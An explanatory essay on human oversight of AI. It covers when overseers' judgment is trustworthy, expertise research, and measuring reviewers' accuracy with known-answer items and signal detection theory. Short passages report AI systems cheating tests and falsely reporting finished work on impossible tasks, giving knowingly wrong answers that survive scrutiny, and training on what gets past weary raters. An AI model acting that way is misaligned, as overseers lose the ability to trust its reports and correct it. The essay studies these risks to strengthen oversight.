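# Keeping human overseers inside the conditions where their judgment is trustworthy

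## What overseers do and how they leave their range of competence

Human oversight of AI means having people judge what an AI system produces or does, and letting their judgment decide what happens next. These people are called overseers, and their verdicts help to train a system, approve its actions or stop it. The practice is common, including for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as running code, editing files or using websites. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems across 26 domains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports their finding that 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention.

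All of this depends on the overseer's judgment, and people judge some questions well and others badly. Whoever designs the oversight has to find out which questions an overseer judges well, and what might lead a competent overseer to judge questions outside that range.

### Two jobs

Some overseers rate outputs to train a model. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing a person two answers and asking which is better, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. The raters' preferences therefore shape far more answers than the raters ever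 read. Isolated rating errors mostly average out over thousands of comparisons, but the reward model learns to reward mistakes that most raters share, such as preferring confident answers to correct ones.

Other overseers approve or stop a deployed system's actions. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes this as supervising agents "so their failures can be recognized and addressed". A user who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to reach it, so the overseer has to notice when the agent's actions have drifted from the request. An overseer's mistake here has immediate effects, such as a deleted file or a wrong payment.

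One person can follow one agent in detail, but not hundreds. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that at that scale, the overseer's main decision becomes which agents to look at. Overseers also can't tell from a system's accuracy how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%.

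Suppose an engineer at a payments company reviews software changes that AI agents propose. She has written payment code for ten years. The agents send her 200 changes a week, 20 of which contain a serious flaw. If she did nothing else in a forty-hour week, she would have twelve minutes for each change. She stops 14 of the 20 flawed changes and wrongly stops 9 of the 180 sound ones, so she approves 177 changes a week, 6 of them flawed. If the company also uses her approvals and rejections to train the next version of its agents, she is doing two jobs, screening changes and supplying training data, perhaps without knowing it.

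### When a judgment deserves trust

Running the software will show whether one of those changes charges customers twice, whatever the engineer thought when she approved it. The result is the ground truth, the correct answer to a case, which someone can establish independently of the overseer. Comparing her judgments with the ground truth shows how often she is wrong and how well calibrated she is, meaning how closely her stated confidence matches her actual accuracy. If she is well calibrated, about 80 in 100 of the changes she calls 80% likely to be sound will turn out to be sound.

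The engineer's range of competence is the set of questions and working conditions in which someone knows, or can show, that her error rate is acceptably low. It might include changes to billing code that she reviews in the morning with test results in front of her, but exclude encryption code or the fortieth review of the day. The acceptable rate depends on the stakes. Six misplaced buttons a week would be a nuisance, while six double charges a week might lead a regulator to intervene. The definition also requires evidence, so if she judges encryption code well but nobody has checked, a designer shouldn't rely on her judgment of it.

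*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the observation that even the best human experts know only one small area deeply, so no single person can confirm an answer that draws on several areas. In the paper's example, a cardiologist may be able to say that one option is wrong without being able to say which one is right. That is still useful, but much less informative than identifying the correct answer.

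People often leave their range of competence through distribution shift, a change between the cases they learned from and the cases they now face. The same thing happens to a spam filter trained on last year's email when spammers change their wording. The filter was reliable on messages like those in its training data, but that didn't guarantee it would be reliable on others. People have much the same problem. An engineer's sense that a change "looks wrong" may come from ten years of working with particular colleagues, tools and bugs. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that this kind of intuition is trustworthy only under certain conditions, chiefly regular surroundings and prompt feedback. The writer Wei Dai has extended the worry from skills to values, arguing that people too may have "safety problems" in situations far from those that formed them.

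The comparison has limits, because a person can notice that a case is strange and then slow down, look something up or ask a colleague. A spam filter does none of this unless somebody builds it in. But people take these steps only after they notice the strangeness, and a case can look ordinary even when it is unfamiliar in ways that matter.

### The dependency problem

People most want AI's help with tasks that exceed their own abilities. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Jan Leike preferred to think of the supervision problem as one of hard tasks, since those are the reason anyone wants a very capable agent. But people also have to rely on their own judgment to evaluate the help they get on these tasks. This is the dependency problem: when people's judgment is weaker, the help is more valuable to them but harder for them to check.

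Overseers can check some work they could not have produced. Someone who could never have found a proof can still run a proof checker on it, and an engineer can run a test suite on code she could not have written. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks like these crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, those "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". On these tasks, human approval no longer indicates correctness, and training a model on more approval will not fix that.

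Bowkis and colleagues examine plans to have AI agents do most alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Such a plan would end in an estimate of how safe the next, more capable system is, and an error in that estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous system in good faith. Scientists have corrected widely shared errors before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until later experiment and theory ruled it out. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of correction needs failures that are safe to learn from, and a mistaken safety assessment may not leave any. The engineer faces a milder version of this problem. A broken checkout page brings complaints within the hour, but a hole in an access check may produce no signal until somebody exploits it.

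Measurements of dishonest output also depend on ground truth. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. The testers could count these cases because they knew beforehand that no honest success was possible. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are fairly easy to catch today, but they are concerned with tasks for which nobody has an answer key.

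Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided, for example by giving a rater an AI assistant that points out possible errors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, funds work on these methods, and its *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes the basic idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that supervision gets harder as a system becomes more capable relative to its overseer, so their approach uses AI for part of the oversight of sufficiently powerful systems. However, somebody still has to decide whether the assisting AI deserves trust. Scalable oversight is also mostly research so far, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from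 Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using these methods in production.

Alignment depends heavily on human judgment, but Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly not studied it closely in this setting. *AI alignment is a human problem* points out that human judgments enter at every stage of aligning a modern model, because people curate the training data, supply the preferences, audit the finished system and monitor it while it works. It argues that AI systems now solve expert-level problems yet fail in ways that people find unintuitive, and that they lack the social norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate to another human. The central task is therefore to amplify the human signal so that it stays reliable as the volume of AI behaviour grows and more of it lies beyond unaided expertise. The paper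 names five bottlenecks. People's judgments are biased and shift with the context. Their values differ, and they argue over them. They can attend to only so much and get through only so many cases. They have a limited ability to reason counterfactually, that is, to work out what would happen if things were otherwise. They also struggle to verify work outside their expertise.

The engineer runs into most of these bottlenecks. Twelve minutes per change limits how much attention each one gets, and encryption code is beyond the engineer's expertise. Predicting what a change would do on a day when the bank's servers are down requires counterfactual reasoning. Contested values are a different kind of difficulty, because two reasonable people may disagree about how much customer data a feature should collect, and there may be no correct answer. The idea of a range of competence therefore fits contested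 values less well than it fits the other four bottlenecks.

Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI safety needs social scientists* that only experiments on people could settle how to train AI to do what people want. Psychologists have documented for decades that irrelevant alternatives shift people's choices and that an arbitrary starting number pulls their estimates toward it. But Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues acknowledge in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that researchers have rarely applied this literature to the rating of open-ended text. It is reasonable to expect the same effects in people who rate AI output, but there is still little direct evidence, and the original findings come from somewhat different tasks.

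"Largely a human problem" may be a little strong. The same workshop paper mentions that training a model on examples of insecure code can cause bad behaviour in many unrelated settings. Better raters might not have prevented that, because the surprise was in how the model generalised from the examples. The narrower claim seems right: human judgment is a component of nearly every safeguard, and few people have tested it as one.

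### Three ways out of range

An overseer can leave their range of competence because the AI system presents cases that people judge badly, because the world changes, or because their own skill declines. All three look the same from outside, since the overseer keeps approving and more of the approvals are wrong. But the causes differ enough that a check for one can miss another.

First, the system can change. The engineer learned to spot trouble from cues, the features of a case that she uses to judge it. Human colleagues in a hurry tend to leave untidy code, so untidiness became a useful warning. That cue stops working with an AI agent, which can write tidy code whether or not the code is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe "alien mistakes" that do not resemble human ones. In their example, a research agent builds a test for covert scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which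 alerts the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer would be unlikely to look for it. Suppose the agents at the payments company move on to code that handles many payments at once, where flaws depend on split-second timing. The engineer now stops only 5 of the 20 flawed changes each week, so 15 go live instead of 6. She has lost no skill, and on a test made from last year's changes she would still catch 14 in 20.

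The system may also present cases that are hard to judge because training has favoured whatever human judges approve of. Shah and colleagues describe the worst version, in which a system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it knows they are incorrect. Unfamiliar material alone can also lead the engineer to judge wrongly.

The world can change while the agents and the engineer stay the same. For years the company's bank ignored duplicate payment requests, so code that resent a request after a delay was harmless, and the engineer approved hundreds of changes that did this. Then the bank changes its system, and the second request causes a second charge. The code she is reviewing looks exactly like code that has passed review for years. Even the old test would not reveal her mistakes, because its answer key predates the change and would count her wrong verdicts as right.

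An overseer's judgment can also get worse while the cases and the world stay the same. Some of this decline is temporary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear scrutiny down until review becomes a reflex, and how automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it, leads reviewers to stop forming their own picture of the task. A night's sleep may cure the tiredness, but deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task, lasts longer. If the engineer has written no payment code herself for a year, she may stop 10 of 20 flawed changes where she once stopped 14, on the same kind of change. Giving her last year's test again would reveal this decline, but somebody would have to think of doing so. According to the paper, the erosion can begin long before any particular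 failure gets through.

Weakened approval can also affect training. If the company trains its next agents on the engineer's verdicts when she is tired and out of practice, those agents learn what gets past her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a system optimised against such raters would come to reward the conditions that make its oversight ineffective. This is a prediction based on known effects such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The paper would still allow preference ratings as part of oversight, provided someone audits the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality.

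## Deciding which questions an overseer can be trusted on

A designer can roughly work out the limits of an overseer's competence before any AI output arrives for review. Job titles and years of service are weak evidence, because the same person may judge one kind of question expertly and a related kind no better than a beginner. It is more useful to check whether a question offers reliable cues and whether the overseer has had a chance to learn them.

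### Valid cues and practice

When Kahneman and Klein began the work that became *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of one plan, imagine how it would go, and act on it if they see no problem. He admired how well this worked. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he understood each candidate, and he still felt sure after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

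Their joint explanation starts from the psychologist Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings up something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This can amount to skill only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning features with a stable link to what will happen or to what would work, and the person has learned those cues through long practice with fast, clear feedback. Buildings often show signs before they collapse in a fire, and experienced commanders have seen many fires. A share trader has no such signs to recognise, however long she practises, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up.

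Practice can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" when its feedback misleads people. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which spread the disease he had predicted.

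Incomplete feedback can mislead. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe managers who see how the people they hired perform but never how the rejected candidates would have performed. The payments engineer has the same problem. If the agents rewrite every change she blocks, nobody finds out which of those changes were sound, and she keeps distrusting the features that made her suspicious. She learns that a change she approved was flawed only if it causes visible trouble.

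These conditions apply to intuition. An overseer who runs a test or adds up a column of figures doesn't need to rely on intuition, so good checks extend the range of questions she can judge. But she has to use them. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. Simple addition shows that this would make the total $1.20, yet about half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. If an overseer's competence on a question depends on a check, the designer should build the check into the review instead of trusting her to remember it.

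### One profession, several levels of skill

By the early 1990s, decision researchers kept finding that experts judged poorly, while cognitive scientists kept finding that they performed very well. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, pointed out that the two groups had studied different jobs. Decision researchers had mostly looked at fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and cognitive scientists at static fields, such as physics. He argued that competence depends not only on knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills and decision strategies, but also on a suitable task, which earlier research had neglected.

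Shanteau's survey of the evidence found real expertise among groups including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, admissions officers and intelligence analysts. People tended to perform well when the material stayed the same, when they were judging things rather than behaviour, when feedback was available, and when problems were predictable, repetitive and could be split into parts. These features tend to occur together, so we can't tell from the lists which matters most, but they are still useful for comparing oversight jobs. A finished code change stays the same during review and can be split into parts, whereas an agent at work keeps changing the situation, and its overseer has to judge what it will do next.

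Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were expert in some of their activities and not in others. An auditor may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. An overall average doesn't show these differences. The engineer catches 14 of 20 flawed changes, or 70%, but she might be catching 12 of 13 billing mistakes (92%) and only 2 of the 7 other flaws (29%).

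The accuracy of a judgment can depend more on the task than on the person making it. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, studied forecasts of temperature and precipitation. The forecasters were highly accurate, and the differences between the two tasks were much greater than the differences between forecasters. A company that wants fewer mistakes may therefore gain more by changing which questions it asks its overseers than by looking for better ones.

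Some questions are too hard for anyone to answer reliably. Beginning in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events. He collected more than 80,000 estimates and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Kahneman and Klein report that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, while Larrick and Feiler describe political pundits as marginally better than novices. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the forecasters, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to predict far ahead. If they are right, nobody can reliably judge whether an AI system will still be safe to use in ten years, and a designer should not ask an overseer to certify that it will be.

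Rewording a question can turn it into one that an overseer can answer reliably. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can estimate what a company's shares are worth today, because there are good cues and a fairly simple rule for combining them, but cannot reliably predict how the price will change. Similarly, the engineer has much more evidence for answering "does this change follow our refund rules?" than "will this change cause trouble?"

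A formula may do better than a person where the cues are real but weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgment with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. People struggle to detect weak patterns and to weigh them the same way every time, while a formula is consistent. Kahneman and Klein would still keep a person in charge of the formula to watch for changes that make it obsolete.

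### Experts on unfamiliar material

An expert's advantage can depend heavily on familiar patterns. After a glance at a position from a real game, chess masters can reconstruct it much more accurately than novices. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon found that this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. They proposed that masters remember meaningful groups of pieces, and a random board contains few of them.

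Later work qualified this result. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) combined 28 samples, with 903 participants, from fields including games, music and programming. Expertise still correlated with memory for random material, at 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that may have gone unpublished. For programmers recalling shuffled lines of code, the correlation was 0.36. Sala and Gobet think this is because small familiar patterns turn up by chance even in shuffled material, and experts know more of them. Remembering shuffled code is very different from judging whether unfamiliar code works, but it is reasonable to expect that the engineer's advantage in judgment would also shrink on an unfamiliar design without vanishing.

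An overseer may also fail to notice the unfamiliar thing. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts that 20 of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task.

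In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) reviewed 14 articles on the subject and concluded that most could not separate inattentional blindness from other reasons for missing things. For oversight, the misses matter more than their exact cause. Missing a gorilla in a lung scan harms nobody, but some of the misses involve real disease. They describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

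The instructions probably caused much of that difference. If so, what an overseer can reliably judge depends partly on what she was asked to look for. The engineer might spot a missing permission check whenever she looks for one but overlook it while checking invoice totals. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a reviewer whose different expectations or goals would make the unexpected object relevant.

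### Confidence when questions get harder

Some professionals come close to being able to report the limits of their own competence, which would be a useful ability in overseers. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study in which it rained 90% of the times that meteorologists had predicted a 90% chance of rain. Kahneman and Klein write that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their field. People in such jobs work with standard methods, get clear feedback and face direct consequences when they are wrong.

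Elsewhere, confidence is a poor guide. Kahneman and Klein explain that it often reflects how consistent the available information is, rather than its quality, so weak but repetitive evidence can feel convincing. Larrick and Feiler describe a test in which information technology experts and undergraduates answered questions about technology by giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, and in both groups fewer than half of the ranges contained the answer.

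A more extreme mistake is claiming to know things that do not exist, which Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning studied in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes the experiments. In one, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their familiarity with 15 financial terms, three of which the researchers had invented, such as "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiarity they claimed with the invented terms. The pattern remained in another experiment, in which the researchers warned 49 participants that some terms would be fake. In a third, an easy geography quiz made people feel more knowledgeable, and they then claimed more familiarity with American places that did not exist.

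The participants in those experiments felt expert, which is different from being expert. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) pooled 17 studies and found that people who really knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of nonexistent terms, though only modestly. A little education, however, may make people more likely to overclaim. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more knowledge of bogus terms than students from a comparison class. The same happened with a class on psychology and law, and the difference lasted at least two years. A two-day security course might therefore make the engineer more willing to approve encryption code without making her much better at judging it.

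Real experts can also be confident when they are wrong. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts with nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as nonexperts who were wrong. A colleague who defers to the engineer because she sounds sure will therefore sometimes accept her mistakes.

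People also seem to become more overconfident as questions get harder. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on hard sets of questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Other researchers repeatedly found the same pattern, which became known as the hard-easy effect. If the effect is real, it makes the dependency problem worse.

Psychologists have argued ever since about how much of the effect is a statistical artefact. Suppose the engineer says she is 80% sure about everything. She comes out 15 points underconfident on questions she gets right 95% of the time, and 20 points overconfident on questions she gets right 60% of the time. The pattern appears only because her confidence stays the same while her accuracy changes. In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error in people's reports can also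 make them look overconfident, even when their underlying judgments are accurate.

The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that researchers had favoured misleading questions, on which normally good cues fail. When they drew pairs of German cities at random and asked people which was larger, overconfidence practically disappeared. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reviewed many data sets in 2000 and concluded that little of the hard-easy effect remained once they allowed for such problems. However, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had found in 1992 that random selection did not always remove overconfidence. When people compared randomly paired American states on their high-school graduation rates, they were right about half the time, but their average confidence was roughly two-thirds.

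The artefact explanation therefore seems to account for a good part of the effect, but probably not all of it. A designer can act before this is settled, because if the engineer says 80% and is right 60% of the time, her stated confidence is unsafe to use on those questions, whatever the cause. However, her worst score in a small sample will often be partly bad luck, so she should judge new cases of that question type before anyone concludes that she cannot handle it.

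### Skill that carries over

Expertise transfers to some new cases. Larrick and Feiler report that physics experts sort problems by their underlying principle, such as conservation of momentum, while novices look at surface features, such as whether a problem involves a slope. The principle still applies when those features change. They also report that kidney specialists fall back on basic science more than medical students do when a patient's symptoms form a complex pattern.

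Experience can also help people notice surprises. Hults and colleagues cite a simulated traffic stop in which a gun lay in plain view on the dashboard. About 58% of police trainees missed it. Experienced officers did better, but 33% of them still missed it. Experience may have helped because guns are relevant to police work, whereas gorillas are not relevant to radiology.

Some reasoning skills transfer between fields. Larrick and Feiler report that brief training in the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are more reliable than small ones, improved people's reasoning about a variety of everyday decisions. Brief training in weighing costs and benefits, which includes ignoring money already spent, carried over to new contexts and in some cases still helped a month later. But they doubt that general skill is enough. They expect a good general reasoner to be able to structure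 a problem and gather evidence fairly, but not to know which cues matter in an unfamiliar field.

Transfer also depends on people realising that a case is new. Larrick and Feiler describe a study of consumers reading about a new allergy medicine. Those who knew a lot about the subject learned less than those who knew little, apparently because they assumed they had nothing to learn. When a cue indicated that the product was new, the knowledgeable consumers paid attention and learned more than the others. Labelling an AI design as unfamiliar takes little effort and may help an experienced engineer use what she knows.

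This suggests that the engineer should trust some of her cues further than others. She knows that a payment request may arrive twice and that code must not charge the customer both times. This requirement follows from how payments work, so it applies whether a colleague or an AI agent wrote the code. Tidiness, by contrast, was a useful cue only because of how her human colleagues work.

### Sorting the engineer's questions

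James Shanteau and Len Dalgleish argue in *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) that researchers should assess experts on the specific tasks they perform, not on general characteristics. A designer can do the same by splitting the overseer's role into types of question. For each type, the designer can ask what cues the overseer uses, why those cues should work, how soon errors come to light, and how many past cases resemble the current one.

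Asking the engineer directly how she decides may not reveal the cues she uses. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and compiled a list of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The payments company could likewise ask the engineer what she noticed in each of a dozen flaws she caught and a dozen she missed.

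Suppose the company does this and arrives at the following answers.

| Question type | Cues she uses | Why they work | When errors come to light | Similar past cases | Starting decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Compiler messages | The language has fixed rules | Within seconds | Thousands | Leave it to the compiler |
| Business logic | Billing rules, test results, totals that should match | They follow from contracts and arithmetic | Within days, through complaints or mismatched accounts | Hundreds | Trust her on rules she has worked with |
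| Security | Known warning signs, such as a missing permission check | They mark known flaws, but attackers look for new ones | After months, or never | A few dozen | Trust her to reject, but not to approve |
| Effects on other systems | Her memory of what depends on the code | They work only while her picture is complete | After days or weeks, often in another team's records | A few dozen | Ask the other system's owner as well |
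| Unfamiliar design by an AI | Tidiness, clear explanations | No known reason | Unknown | None | Do not rely on her approval alone |

The security row separates two judgments that a single approve-or-reject decision would combine. The overseer has good grounds for stopping a change when she recognises a known flaw in it, but if she recognises nothing, she has learned only that the change lacks the flaws she knows. Years without a reported break-in add little to that knowledge.

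Business logic looks safest, since the cues have clear reasons behind them and customers complain quickly when a charge is wrong. But the decision to trust her there covers only rules she has worked with. If the company starts selling in a country whose tax rules she has never handled, the new questions need their own row, with no past cases. Customers may also complain less when they are undercharged than when they are overcharged, so the designer should ask how soon each kind of error would be discovered.

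One code change can raise several of these questions. A new refund feature may involve familiar billing rules, a permission check and a design that nobody at the company has seen. If the engineer has a single "approve" button, she appears to vouch for all three. The company could instead have her state which questions her approval covers, and require some other check on the rest before the change goes live.

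Dividing the role into broad types of question hides weak spots, as the 70% average did, but very narrow types contain too few cases to learn from. The agents send about 520 flawed changes in half a year. If one flaw in fifty concerned encryption, there would be about ten cases, not enough to tell a good reviewer of encryption code from a lucky one. A reasonable rule is to split a type only when its cases differ in their cues or in the reasons for trusting those cues.

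The engineer should help fill in the table, since she knows the work, but she should not have the last word on her own limits. Kahneman and Klein warn that both professionals and the people who observe them find it difficult to locate the boundaries of true expertise. The starting decisions are therefore hypotheses, and the company needs to test each row that relies on her judgment before counting it as within her competence. It can do this with known-answer items, which are cases with established correct answers mixed into her normal work.

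## Measuring an overseer's accuracy and confidence

To test a row of its table, the payments company would work in this order:

1. Choose one type of question and write down what counts as a serious flaw.
2. Decide how many misses and false alarms would be acceptable, before anyone has seen a result.
3. Collect flawed and sound cases whose ground truth someone has established without relying on her judgment.
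4. Mix these known-answer items, unmarked, into her normal work.
5. Record her verdict and her confidence on each one before she learns the answer.
6. Work out her error rates, how uncertain they are, and whether she did better than someone who accepted everything.

A company that skips the second step and sees the results first will probably find them acceptable, because otherwise it would have to change how it works.

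### Hits and false alarms

Suppose the agents have improved, so that only 2% of their changes now contain a serious flaw. The engineer reviews 1,000 changes over five weeks. She flags 80% of the flawed changes (her hit rate) and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones (her false-alarm rate).

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She flags | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| She approves | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

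Only about a quarter of her flags point to a real flaw, and the other 49 are false alarms. The share is low mostly because flaws are rare. If 10% of the changes were flawed and she judged just as well, 64% of her flags would be right. The share of correct flags is therefore a poor measure of her skill, though it matters to whoever has to deal with the flags.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 changes use an unfamiliar design, and that these contain 5 of the 20 flaws. She catches 14 of the 15 familiar flaws but only 2 of the 5 unfamiliar ones, so her overall hit rate is still 80%. But if her false-alarm rate is about 5% on both types, 1 of the 842 familiar changes she approves is flawed, compared with 3 of the 93 unfamiliar ones. An approval is about 27 times as likely to be wrong if the design is unfamiliar. If half of the next 1,000 changes used such designs, she would let through about 16 flaws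 instead of 4, with no change in her skill on either type.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer can raise her hit rate just by flagging more cases, without getting better at spotting flaws. If she flags every case, she catches every flaw, but her flags don't help anyone tell which cases are flawed. Signal detection theory therefore measures sensitivity separately from the decision threshold, or criterion. Sensitivity is how well she can tell flawed cases from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence she needs before she flags a case.

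Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain the usual model. Every case gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Flawed cases give her more on average, but the two distributions overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, sensitivity is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

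d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The engineer's d′ is therefore about 2.5. A common measure of the threshold is c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. Hers is about 0.4, and a positive value means she leans towards approving.

The company can use these numbers to estimate the effects of a stricter review. If she lowered her threshold until she caught 90% of flaws, and her d′ stayed the same, her false-alarm rate would rise to about 11%. For every 1,000 changes, she would catch two more flaws and block 63 more sound changes.

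That estimate may be too optimistic. Sterchi and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 31 airport security officers inspected simulated X-ray images, sometimes in their normal way and sometimes under instructions to flag bags more readily. If d′ measured only skill, it should have stayed the same, but it fell when the officers flagged more. A related measure stayed constant:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

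The added term, s, is the width of the distribution for harmless bags divided by the width for dangerous ones. In a second experiment, with 124 officers, s was about 0.5, possibly because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, which makes the suspicion they cause vary more. Flaws in code also vary in how hard they are to spot. If s were 0.5 for the engineer too, catching 90% of flaws would mean a false-alarm rate of about 22%, and she would block an additional 169 sound changes instead of 63. Sterchi and colleagues recommend always reporting dₐ, with s set to 0.5, alongside d′ when nobody has measured the full trade-off. The company could also ask her to review one batch more strictly, then count the flaws she catches and the sound changes she blocks.

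### Scoring confidence

The Brier score measures how accurate someone's stated probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If an engineer says a change is 80% likely to be sound, her score for that prediction is 0.04 if the change is sound and 0.64 if it is flawed.

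When flaws are rare, a good score can be meaningless. If 2% of changes are flawed, someone who says "98% likely to be sound" about every change without reading any is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.02. The engineer's score has to be lower than that before the company can learn anything about individual changes from her confidence.

The mix of test items also affects calibration. In normal work, 931 of her 935 approvals are right, so she can reasonably be more than 99% sure of a typical approval. Suppose the company tests her on a set in which half the changes are flawed, and she judges exactly as well as before. She will approve 20% of the flawed changes and 95% of the sound ones, so only about 83% of her approvals will be right. If nobody tells her about the mix, she will look badly overconfident, although the same confidence would be justified in her normal work.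 The company should either test calibration on the normal mix or correct for the difference.

### How many test items

Suppose the company wants to show that her miss rate on billing flaws is below 5%. If it were exactly 5%, her chance of catching all n flawed items would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So if she catches 59 out of 59, the company can be 95% confident that her miss rate is below 5%, at least on flaws like those in the test. Sound items don't count towards the 59, because they can only reveal false alarms.

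If she misses one, she needs 93 items in total to support the same claim. Showing that her miss rate is below 1% would take 299 items without a miss. Each type of question needs its own set, which is another reason to avoid splitting her work into very narrow types.

An overseer with an 80% hit rate has about a two-in-a-million chance of catching all 59. She would probably miss about 12, and the company could then say only that her miss rate was between about 12% and 32%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit the company chose beforehand.

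Planting known flaws is much faster than waiting for real ones. At 200 changes a week, 59 real flaws would take about 15 weeks to arrive, across all types of question together. Somebody would also have to find the ones she had approved. With 4 flaws among 935 approvals, a second reviewer would have to check more than 200 approvals for each miss, and might overlook it too.

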